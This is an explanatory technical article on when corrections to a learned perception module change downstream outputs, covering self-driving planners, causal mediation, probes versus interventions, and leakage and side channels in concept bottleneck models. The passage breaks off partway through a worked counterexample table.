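# When a learned perception module is corrected, which later outputs change?

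## What it means for a correction to reach later outputs

Many AI systems have a learned perception module, which turns raw input such as camera images into information about the world, and later parts that use this information to predict, plan or act. A belief here is what the module's output or internal activity indicates about the world, such as "that is a pedestrian". The term is functional and implies nothing about consciousness. Because beliefs can be wrong, engineers sometimes let a safety monitor, a second model or a human operator replace one with a different value while the system runs. This replacement is called an override, and it is also a correction if the new value is true.

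Suppose a car's perception module labels a person at the kerb as a signpost, and a monitor overrides the label. The dashboard screen changes to "pedestrian", but the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, keeps the same plan. This happens even though no component has failed, because the screen takes its text from the label, while the planner takes most of its information from numbers in earlier layers of the network, which the monitor did not change.

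A downstream output is a later prediction, plan or action that is supposed to depend on the belief, such as the car's planned path. A correction propagates when it changes a downstream output in the direction that the new belief implies. In this car, the correction changed what the screen showed but not the planned path.

### Features, heads and side channels

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. These intermediate numbers are called learned features because training, rather than a programmer, determines what each one represents, adjusting them until the final outputs are correct. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a research system from Waymo, the robotaxi company, that computes an "object vector" for each thing in the scene.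 The vector's format is also learned during training.

A network that produces several kinds of output usually computes one set of features and passes it to several heads. Each head turns the shared features into one output, so one head may produce object labels and another the planned path. The label and the path then both depend on the shared features, but neither has to depend on the other. A side channel is any route by which information reaches an output without passing through the overridden belief.

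Side channels are useful because the word "pedestrian" drops nearly everything else the camera captured about the person, while the learned features keep much of it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a deployed system that has both routes. Its components pass rich learned features to each other, and the model also produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements, which Waymo uses for several purposes, including checking the system's work as it drives.

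### A worked example

Suppose a planner computes a braking score from two numbers:

braking score = a × label + b × hidden feature

The label is 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 otherwise. The hidden feature is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same image. Training has fixed the weights a and b, and the car brakes when the score exceeds 0.5. Real planners combine thousands of numbers and rarely just add them, but two are enough to show the problem.

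In each of two cars, the perception module has missed a pedestrian, leaving the label at 0 and the feature at 0.1, and a monitor sets the label to 1. In the feature-driven car, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the score rises from 0.08 to 0.28 and the car does not brake. In the label-driven car, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.82 and the car brakes.

Ordinary driving would not have revealed the difference. Suppose that when the module recognises a pedestrian on its own, the label is 1 and the feature is 0.9, so both cars brake.

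| Situation | Label | Feature | Feature-driven car | Label-driven car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08, drives on | 0.02, drives on |
| Missed pedestrian, label overridden | 1 | 0.1 | 0.28, drives on | 0.82, brakes |
| Pedestrian recognised, or a convincing false alarm | 1 | 0.9 | 0.92, brakes | 0.98, brakes |
| False alarm, label overridden | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72, brakes | 0.18, drives on |

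The last row shows the opposite case from the missed pedestrian. When a monitor correctly deletes a phantom, the feature-driven car still brakes for it. In that car the label can add at most 0.2 to the score, so an override to "pedestrian" causes braking only if the feature is already above 0.375, meaning the network had partly detected the person without the override.

### Effects through the belief and around it

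The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard notation for this kind of operation. The expression do(label = 1) means that something outside the system sets the label to 1, whatever its usual causes would have produced. This differs from observing a label of 1, because when the module outputs 1 on its own, the feature is usually also high, so the label predicts braking very well in both cars. Under do(label = 1), the feature stays at 0.1, and the prediction fails in one of the cars.

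*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses a medical example to separate the routes by which a drug affects a disease. The drug acts on the disease directly, but it also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable that lies on a path between cause and outcome. To isolate the indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken if they had received the drug.

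Overriding a label has the same form. The cause is the change from a missed pedestrian to a recognised one, the mediator is the label, and the outcome is braking. The monitor leaves the features unchanged and supplies the label that successful recognition would have produced. This yields the indirect effect, which passes through the label and is 0.20 in the feature-driven car and 0.80 in the label-driven one. The direct effect bypasses the label through the hidden feature and is 0.64 and 0.16, respectively. Overriding the label cannot produce any of the direct effect, however accurate the monitor is.

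The two parts add up to the full change in score (0.84 and 0.96) because the formula is linear. Pearl points out that in nonlinear systems an effect's size depends on the values of the other variables. If the planner multiplied label and feature instead of adding them, the same override would raise the score by 0.1 when the feature is 0.1 and by 0.9 when it is 0.9. Testing an override in easy scenes, where the features already half agree with it, would then be a poor way to predict its effect in the scenes that matter.

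Neural networks suit this analysis unusually well. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that researchers can read every value in a network at once and run long chains of interventions on it, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug. However, a network's individual parameters have no obvious meaning. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated internal parts of language models as mediators of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of such a shift passed through particular neurons, they set those neurons to the values they take under the changed sentence while keeping the original sentence as input. The direct and indirect effects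 summed to roughly the total, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. This result gives some support to the arithmetic above, but it may not hold for every network.

A designer can also remove the route around the belief. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, built a network in which the image reaches the output only through representations of named concepts, so the direct effect is zero by construction. Corrections may still not work as intended, because a concept's predicted value can carry extra information about the answer, a problem known as leakage.

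### Why decoding a belief does not show that anything uses it

We might try to settle this by looking for the belief inside the network, usually with a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how to record a trained model's internal activity on many inputs and train a small second model, the probe, to predict some property from that activity. If the probe predicts well, the activity contains information about that property.

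The probe is trained after the original network is complete, so its success doesn't show what the network does with the information. Belinkov's review gives two reasons for this concern. Probes extract a fair amount even from networks with random weights, and they can recover a property that was useless for the network's task because it had the same value in every training example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that decodable information may be left over from earlier processing and never used by any later step.

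To show that a network uses an internal value, researchers have to intervene by setting that value by hand and seeing what changes afterwards. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran both kinds of test on one image network, which they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. At each layer, the network keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image. For the intervention, they ran the network on two images, copied the numbers for one patch from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue.

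In the last layers, probes read the total count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations between images had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but copying the activations did change the answer. Moving one object's activations from a two-object image onto the object in a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Probe accuracy was therefore a misleading guide to whether the patches affected the answer in both sets of layers. The images were synthetic and the network small, which limits how far the layer-by-layer pattern generalises, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can decode.

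Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split in a much larger language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Of the features that a truth probe weighted most heavily, only about 12% were also among the features to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

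In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model for driving. It takes in images and text, writes out its reasoning, and then produces actions. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. A simple probe of the model's internal representations told the two apart almost perfectly (0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the model still produced plans that ran into it. Cercola and colleagues therefore distinguish availability, whether the network represents the hazard, from authority, whether changing the hazard changes the action enough. They also checked that the model could produce a safe stop, since a model that couldn't brake would produce the same collisions.

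### Three questions about any override

After a correction, we can ask whether a later output changes, whether it changes in the direction that the new belief implies, and whether it becomes more accurate or safer. The answers can differ, although they are the same in the label-driven car.

Whether the output changed depends on which output one measures. In the feature-driven car, the braking score more than tripled after the override, but the car's behaviour stayed the same.

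Later outputs also often change in no consistent direction. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited pedestrians out of real driving images and compared the plans of six driving models with and without them. This changes the input rather than overriding a belief, but the same questions apply. The pedestrian's presence moved the plan in 121 cases, away from the person in 43 and closer in 42. Counting only changed plans would have credited the models with responding to pedestrians in all 121 cases, even though, taken together, their plans were about as likely to move toward the person as away.

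An output can also move in the right direction and still be unsafe. In 24 replayed scenes, Cercola and colleagues stopped a car ahead so that the model could avoid it only by braking. The model drove about 2 m/s slower than when the other car kept moving, but still hit the stopped car in 13 scenes. Nor does a strong, consistent shift in outputs necessarily improve accuracy. In one test by Tiwari and colleagues on 800 statements, the deletion changed "true" to "false" 86 times and "false" to "true" only 4 times. The model's accuracy did not improve, because its answers shifted towards "false" whether or not the statements were false.

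### Where an override can enter

In the braking example, the override was in the label. It could also be placed elsewhere, and its location largely determines which later outputs can change in response.

- A final label. This is the easiest value to find and to check, and the override reaches only those parts that take the label as input.
- A hidden representation, meaning the features themselves. A change made before the heads branch off can reach all of them at once. Someone first has to work out which numbers encode the belief, and a duplicate copy elsewhere in the network may survive the edit.
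- Written reasoning. Some models produce a text about the scene before they act, and a monitor can rewrite it. The action follows only as far as the action generator depends on the text. When Cercola and colleagues swapped the text in Alpamayo-1.5, the planned forward motion shifted less than for any other input they tested.
- The estimate handed to a controller, such as the distance to an obstacle. A controller that computes its braking from that distance has to respond to a new value. Cercola and colleagues did something close to this when they fed the obstacle's exact position and size into the step that generates the path. The share of plans that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, with the network's weights and its view of the scene unchanged.
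- The action itself. A separate layer can reject or replace a plan whatever the network believes. Waymo has a layer of this kind that verifies the paths its learned model generates.

A monitor's output may also never feed into the network it monitors. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) use a probe to warn of upcoming failures in driving networks, and by design the warning does not change the driving.

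Overriding the action can hide the fact that a belief never reached the planner. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, fitted an experimental planner in a real test car with a display of the concepts behind its decisions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, recounts that the car detected a cyclist and stopped, as it should, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. The safety driver noticed and became more careful. Later analysis found that a backup safety system had braked the car.

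## Correcting concepts in image classifiers that predict through them

In the braking example, the hidden feature reached the planner without passing through the label. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier designed to prevent this kind of bypass. It predicts a set of named properties, called concepts, and computes its answer from those predictions alone. Researchers had tried the idea by 2009. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), partly so that a person could correct a concept and have the model update its answer.

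### From an image to concepts to an answer

The model has a concept predictor, which turns the image into one score per concept, and a label predictor, which turns those scores into the answer. To build one, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary image network, resized one layer to hold one score per concept, and added a training penalty for scores that differed from the values human annotators had given. The model needs these annotations only during training.

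In one task, the model uses 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as "red wing", to identify which of 200 species a bird in a photograph belongs to. In the other, it uses ten graded concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to rate the severity of arthritis in a knee X-ray on a four-level scale.

Suppose a radiologist sees that the model has scored an image artefact as a bone spur. She replaces that score, and the label predictor runs again on the new value and the nine unchanged ones. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's predicted values with the annotators' values. On the knee task, correcting two concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

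They also trained a network with separate heads for concepts and species. It had the lowest species error of all their models, 16.2%, but overriding one of its concept predictions cannot change its species prediction.

### Three ways of training the two parts

Koh and colleagues trained the concept predictor and the label predictor in three ways that differ in what the label predictor learns from. An ordinary network without concepts had an error of 0.441 grades on knees and 17.5% on birds.

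| Training | The label predictor learns from | Knee error | Bird error | Response to corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The annotators' true values | 0.435 | 24.0% | Best of the three on both tasks when many concepts are corrected |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished concept predictor | 0.418 | 24.3% | Improves on both tasks, but less |
| Joint | Scores from a concept predictor that is still learning alongside it | 0.418 | 19.9% | Improves on knees, not on birds |

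The training method explains this pattern. An independently trained label predictor learns only from true concept values, which are what a person supplies in a correction. Without corrections, it does slightly worse on knee X-rays because it receives imperfect predictions, which it was not trained on. Joint training lets the concept scores drift from their intended meaning whenever that improves the final prediction.

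In joint training, the weight on concept errors controls how far the predicted concepts can drift from the true ones. When Koh and colleagues lowered this weight from 1 to 0.01 in the knee model, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. So correcting concepts to their true values can make the answer worse, even when the model predicts only from the concepts.

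Accuracy before correction was a poor predictor of how much corrections helped. When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's small three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer, concept and label accuracy stayed about the same, but corrections became less effective. They had no explanation for this.

In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor reads raw scores that have not been converted to probabilities, and no finite raw score corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected concept's score to the 95th percentile of its training scores if the right answer was "yes" and to the 5th if it was "no". A joint model that read probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error before correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that read raw scores.

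The bird results are also optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept values, so a bird's "true" concept value partly reveals its species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out that the knee concepts, by contrast, can differ between patients with the same grade. The problem with the bird labels matters because much of the evidence comes from these photographs. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models used them, and they list the concept labels as noisy and partly missing.

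### How a true correction can delete the answer

Suppose two species, A and B, both have red wings and differ only in the beak, which is not on the concept list. Joint training still rewards the network for telling them apart, which it can do by giving "red wing" a score of 0.63 for every A and 0.95 for every B. Both scores are above 0.5, so the concept prediction counts as correct for every bird. The label predictor learns to output A when the score is below 0.8 and B when it is above.

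Now a person looks at a photograph of an A, sees that the wing is red, and changes the score from 0.63 to 1. The label predictor then predicts B. The new score is correct, but it replaces the only number that identified the species. This is an example of leakage, and unlike information in a side channel, the leaked information is in the same value that the person overrides.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates the problem using a model that encodes a basketball team's name in the concept "young", which helps it predict "male".

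Researchers measure leakage by comparing predicted concepts with true ones. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed a score based on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the version that Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use, it is

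task leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer)] / H(answer))

where I is mutual information and H(answer) is the total uncertainty about the answer. If A and B are equally common, H(answer) is 1 bit. The true concept is the same for both species and provides 0 bits, while the score settles the matter and provides 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion score applies the same subtraction to pairs of concepts, to detect one concept carrying information about another.

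*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adopts a simpler measure, a model's accuracy minus the best possible accuracy from true concepts. For A and B, that is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points. On real data nobody knows the best possible accuracy, and mutual information is hard to estimate, so *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) tests its measure on synthetic data in which the experimenter controls how much information can leak.

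### Yes-or-no concepts and graded scores

The obvious remedy is to round the concept scores. A model with hard concepts passes only a 0 or a 1 to the label predictor, while a model with soft concepts passes the graded score. Rounding turns both 0.63 and 0.95 into 1, so correcting either score to 1 changes nothing.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial datasets whose concepts contained no information about the answer. A model with soft concepts reached high accuracy, which could only have come from leakage. With hard concepts, accuracy fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

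However, a hard model can only guess between A and B. In the bird experiments in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), jointly trained models reached 70.8% accuracy with soft concepts and 65.0% with hard ones. The hard models became accurate once most concepts were corrected, but they improved slowly over the first few corrections, which may be all that a person with limited time can make.

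Rounding does not remove all leakage either. Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with the Oracle Impurity Score, which rises when a concept's prediction reveals more about other concepts than the true labels would. The score was 4.69 for the soft model and 4.31 for the hard one. A network can still pass extra information through zeros and ones if it gets a concept wrong in a consistent pattern, for instance by always predicting "no red wing" for one red-winged species.

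### Training against leakage

Galliamov and colleagues kept the graded scores and changed the training instead. They added an information bottleneck, which penalises mutual information between the image and the concepts while still rewarding concepts that help to predict the answer. On birds, the soft joint model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and its impurity score fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. They then corrected groups of related concepts in random order. With the penalty, the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of corrected groups rose from 54.4 to 65.6, and accuracy no longer dipped partway through the corrections.

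On a dataset of animal photographs, the penalty barely changed ordinary accuracy, from 87.6% to 87.8%, but it raised the area under the correction curve from 84.8 to 91.5. Someone comparing the two models only by test accuracy would have had little reason to choose the one that was easier to correct.

The reason the penalty works is less clear. Galliamov and colleagues expected penalised models to keep less information about the image, but their plain concept bottleneck models kept more with the penalty than without it. They suggest that unpenalised training throws away useful information along with the noise. If so, the benefit comes from which information the concepts keep, and simply making them keep less would not reproduce it.

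### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Standard training requires each concept's internal value to be sufficient for predicting the concept, but allows it to contain other information. In the worst case, the part of the network reserved for "red wing" could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective perfectly.

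To measure how much extra information gets through, researchers left some properties off the concept list and tested whether the network's concept values still revealed them. In one set of computer-generated images, the task was to name an object's shape, and the omitted properties included the floor and wall colours and the orientation. A standard model's concept values removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the colours, beyond what the true concepts explained. They also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the orientation, which didn't help with the task, so a reward for better answers cannot be the only cause of leakage.

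Their alternative, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty that pulls the score for each yes-or-no concept towards a fixed number, +3 if present and −3 if absent. In the example, every red-winged bird would then get nearly the same score, whatever its species. These fixed numbers are also the values to insert in a correction. Almudévar and colleagues criticise the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues as a makeshift substitute for the distribution of scores among images that have the concept, which a standard model never learns.

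On the computer-generated images, the strongest penalty reduced both kinds of extra information to zero. On two of the three datasets of real photographs, correcting several concepts could increase the error of standard models, while the minimal models improved more reliably. On the third, where every model leaked little, all the methods responded to corrections almost equally well, as one would expect if leakage caused the standard models' poorer response on the other two.

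The strongest penalty reduced accuracy at naming the shapes from 100% to 30.1%, and accuracy on birds from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider this a defect, since the lost accuracy had depended on information outside the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that this standard would make the models useless in practice, because real concept lists almost always leave out something that matters. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained model, which leaks very little, reached 47.61% accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, and that the extra information can stay as long as it is separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes.

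The proposed way to achieve this is to include corrections in training. At each step, the model also predicts the answer with every concept replaced by its true value, and training penalises any mistakes. In the example, setting "red wing" to 1 erases the 0.63, so the network can distinguish A from B only by storing the difference somewhere the correction does not change. A model trained this way, and deliberately given 500 unlabelled numbers as an extra channel alongside the 22 concepts, reached 73.31% and also did better than the independent model across the range of corrections.

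In a second experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary bird classifier, assigned one internal number to each concept, and overwrote those numbers with the concepts' true values during training. The training objective didn't include predicting the concepts, but the network's answers came to follow corrections, and the assigned numbers came to predict their concepts fairly well (80.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect).

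Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections without this kind of training, and also accepts, without resolving it, the worry that leakage may make corrections fail on images unlike the training data. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position in between, accepting leaked information about the answer if it is well controlled and the concept list is incomplete, but treating leaked information about other concepts as always undesirable.

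The disagreement is largely about what a correction is for. Almudévar and colleagues want a change to "red wing" to alter only that concept, so that any change in the answer can be attributed to the wing. Espinosa Zarlenga wants the answers to be accurate and to improve as people correct more concepts. The second aim seems more important for someone operating a safety monitor, though a model that meets it may still be hard to explain. The two positions are close in practice, since Almudévar and colleagues also suggest adding a separate variable to hold useful information that the concepts leave out.

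### Testing with wrong values as well as right ones

If an answer depends on a concept, a false value for that concept should worsen the answer about as readily as a true value corrects it. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) tested both directions in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, using photographs of birds, animals and faces. They replaced growing numbers of predicted concepts with true values in one run and with deliberately wrong values in another.

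Huang and colleagues compared a standard concept bottleneck model with two other models. The first, a concept embedding model, represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. The second, the grouped model, is a standard model with an added penalty that sorts the image network's feature detectors into groups. They scored each model's "concept integrity", which is high when each group serves mainly one concept and each concept's detectors are mainly in one group. On birds, the grouped model scored 0.617, the standard model 0.500 and the embedding model 0.362.

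On the bird dataset, correcting concepts to their true values helped the grouped model almost as much as the standard model, but helped the embedding model less. When every concept was wrong, the grouped model lost more accuracy than the embedding model. The other two datasets showed a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues took this to suggest that less information bypassed the concepts in the grouped model.

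However, the link to integrity is weaker than it looks. The standard model gained at least as much from true corrections as the grouped model, despite a lower integrity score on all three datasets. On faces, its score was the lowest of the three. The standard model also started from lower accuracy on each dataset, which left it more room to improve. Huang and colleagues ran each model once and describe the link as an association, not a cause.

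The test with wrong values also shows a drawback of making models easy to correct. The more closely an answer follows the model's concepts, the more harm a monitor can do by setting them to wrong values.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a different control, making the usual kind of edit to the wrong concepts. Their model is built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It scores the image and each candidate class name on the same list of concepts, then picks the class whose scores best match the image's, counting only the five concepts that contribute most. To simulate help from a person, they raised the image's score for every concept labelled as present and ran the matching again.

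On ImageNet, a standard test of everyday image recognition, accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The edits fixed 41.08% of the errors and changed 2.67% of the answers that had been right. On birds, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, with 60.67% of the errors fixed and 9.92% of the right answers changed. When Shi and colleagues shuffled which concepts received the increase, accuracy fell to 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on birds, so the gain depended on editing the right concepts. Larger increases to the concepts changed considerably more of the answers that had been right.

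These edits are not quite corrections, because they raise scores that were already high as well as those the model had missed, and they never lower the score of an absent concept. Shi and colleagues labelled the training images with an object detector that searched only for concepts on the true class's list. If they labelled the test images in the same way, a concept marked as present is also a clue to the class, and the rise to 87.06% would overstate what a person could achieve by correcting concepts without already knowing what the picture shows. The shuffled control cannot rule this out, because shuffling also removes the clue.

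## Image classifiers with a second channel around the concept

A concept bottleneck model can use only what its concepts express, apart from information that leaks through its concept scores, and a short concept list leaves a lot out. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the list for photographs of 50 kinds of animal from 85 concepts to 9. A linear classifier given the true values of all nine named the right animal 76.2% of the time, while an ordinary image network reached 92.5%. Better concept predictions could not have closed that gap, since the classifier already had the true values.

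Designers therefore often add a side channel, a set of extra numbers that the network computes from the image and that have no labels to fix their meaning. The label predictor f then computes its answer from the predicted concepts c and the side channel z together:

answer = f(c, z)

Later papers call this design a hybrid concept bottleneck model and cite *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) for the idea. Driving planners that take shared features as input have a similar structure.

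Ideally, z would supply only the information that the concept list omits. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the correct answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They labelled two of the concepts and gave the network one extra number for the third. Over repeated runs, the extra number did not consistently correspond to the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the two labelled ones. Training had rewarded correct answers regardless of which part of the network carried the information.

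This duplication matters once someone corrects a concept, because the correction replaces c but leaves z unchanged, as Kalampalikis and colleagues state for their own model. A person can see from a photograph that a wing is red, but the numbers in z have no names, so nobody can supply their correct values. Running the same image through the network again would produce the same z. If z also encodes "wing not red", the label predictor receives both the correction and the original mistake.

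### Measuring how far the answer follows the concepts

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023), Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues replaced each of the two inputs in turn. One task was to sort photographs into 100 classes. The concepts were 20 broader groups of five classes each, so knowing only the group allows 20% accuracy.

| Model | No change | True concepts | Concepts from a random other image | Random side channel |
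|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Ordinary side channel | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Side channel trained to share little information with the concepts | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

The model with an ordinary side channel lost only one percentage point of accuracy when all its concepts came from the wrong image, but gained 12 points when given the true ones. Tested only with corrections, it would have appeared to rely on its concepts. On bird images, such a test would also have missed a difference between two methods of separating the channel from the concepts. Both gave 96% accuracy with true concepts, but with random concepts one model still reached 60% and the other only 19%.

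Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, found that models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on the side channel even when the task was to add two handwritten digits, for which the concepts contain everything needed. They measured this dependence by comparing each model's normal answer with its answer when the side channel no longer depended on the image, and counting how often the two agreed.

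Some models needed the second channel because a linear label predictor cannot compute "exactly one of these two concepts is true" from the concepts alone, however accurate they are. The channel has to supply combinations such as "the first but not the second". Models with more flexible label predictors also used the channel, even though they didn't need it.

Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for disagreement between the two answers. In a linear model that judged whether a face was young, the largest weights moved from unnamed channel numbers to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%. Across their experiments, the penalty made corrections more effective. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a simpler method, switching off the whole side channel at random during training. In Debot and Marra's comparison on faces, random switching reduced reliance on the channel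 less than the penalty did.

### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga, who argued that some leakage is benign, gives two conditions for the side channel to be harmless. In these conditions, Y is the right answer, X is the image, C is the true concepts, Ĉ is the predicted concepts and Z is the side channel. I(A; B | D) is the information that A and B share once D is known.

Sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

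Whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts, the side channel should contain as well.

Localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except number i". The right-hand side is the information the true concept adds about the answer once the other true concepts are known. The left-hand side is the information the predicted concept adds once the rest of the model's representation is known. If the side channel held a copy of the concept, the left-hand side would be close to zero and the condition would fail.

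A hybrid model can meet both conditions and still respond poorly to corrections, because its response also depends on how the label predictor uses its inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga claims only that a model with an incomplete concept list needs benign leakage to be both accurate and correctable.

Espinosa Zarlenga's method of training on fully corrected concepts promotes sufficiency. It adds a penalty, the endpoint loss:

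endpoint loss = average of L(f(true concepts, z), right answer)

where L measures the error on one image. Suppose that a correction changes only the concept values, that L is the usual loss for classification (cross-entropy), and that the label predictor is flexible enough to be the best possible one. The lowest loss it can reach is then the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing C and Z:

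H(Y | C, Z) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; Z | C)

The data fix H(Y | C), so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; Z | C). That quantity cannot exceed I(Y; X | C), because the network computes Z from the image. Minimising the endpoint loss therefore pushes the model towards sufficiency.

Localisation has no equally convenient loss, because mutual information between long lists of numbers is hard to estimate. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to emerge without one, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the number that the correction sets is simpler than storing the same concept again elsewhere. Some indirect evidence supports this hypothesis. For each bird species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the label predictors of two models, one with a 500-number side channel and one with no channel. With the endpoint loss, the two models had an average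 of 4.31 of the five in common, nearly as many as two models without a channel that started from different random values (4.45). Without the loss, they had 2.01 in common.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues had already found, in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), that hybrid models responded poorly to corrections. Their alternative computes two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to the predicted probability. A correction replaces the blend with one of the two lists. Both lists are computed from the image, so the chosen list still carries information beyond whether the concept is present. During training, they randomly replaced some predicted probabilities with the true values, so the label predictor was trained on corrected inputs too.

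The endpoint loss matters more when the side channel is larger. Marcou and colleagues trained bird classifiers with 22 concepts and a side channel of either 20 or 500 numbers. Corrections improved the answers of the 20-number model even without the endpoint loss. The 500-number model's accuracy hardly changed as they corrected more concepts, unless they added the loss. Their model adjusts its side channel after a correction, but that adjustment alone was not enough for corrections to improve the larger model's accuracy much.

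### A true value that makes the answer worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, asked whether sufficiency and localisation rule out corrections that do damage. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = average loss with S corrected − average loss with nothing corrected

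with the side channel held fixed. A positive value means that true information made the answers worse. They call it endpoint harm when S contains every concept, and partial harm when S leaves some out.

Their counterexample needs one concept and one omitted property. Let C be 1 if a bird's wing is red and U be 1 if its beak is hooked, each with probability one half and independent of the other. Only the wing is on the concept list. The right answer is a number:

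Y = C + 3U

The concept predictor gets the wing wrong with probability 0.1, whatever the bird looks like. The side channel stores Z = Ĉ XOR U, which is 1 if the predicted wing value and the beak value differ and 0 if they match. Applying XOR a second time recovers the beak, so the label predictor outputs

Ĉ + 3 × (Ĉ XOR Z)

Without a correction, this always gets the beak right. Even when Ĉ is wrong, the same wrong value went into Z, and the two mistakes cancel. The answer is then off by 1, because of the wing alone. Correcting the wing removes that error but stops the cancellation. These are the four cases in which the predictor is wrong:

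| True wing C | True beak U | Right answer | Predicted wing | Channel Z | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

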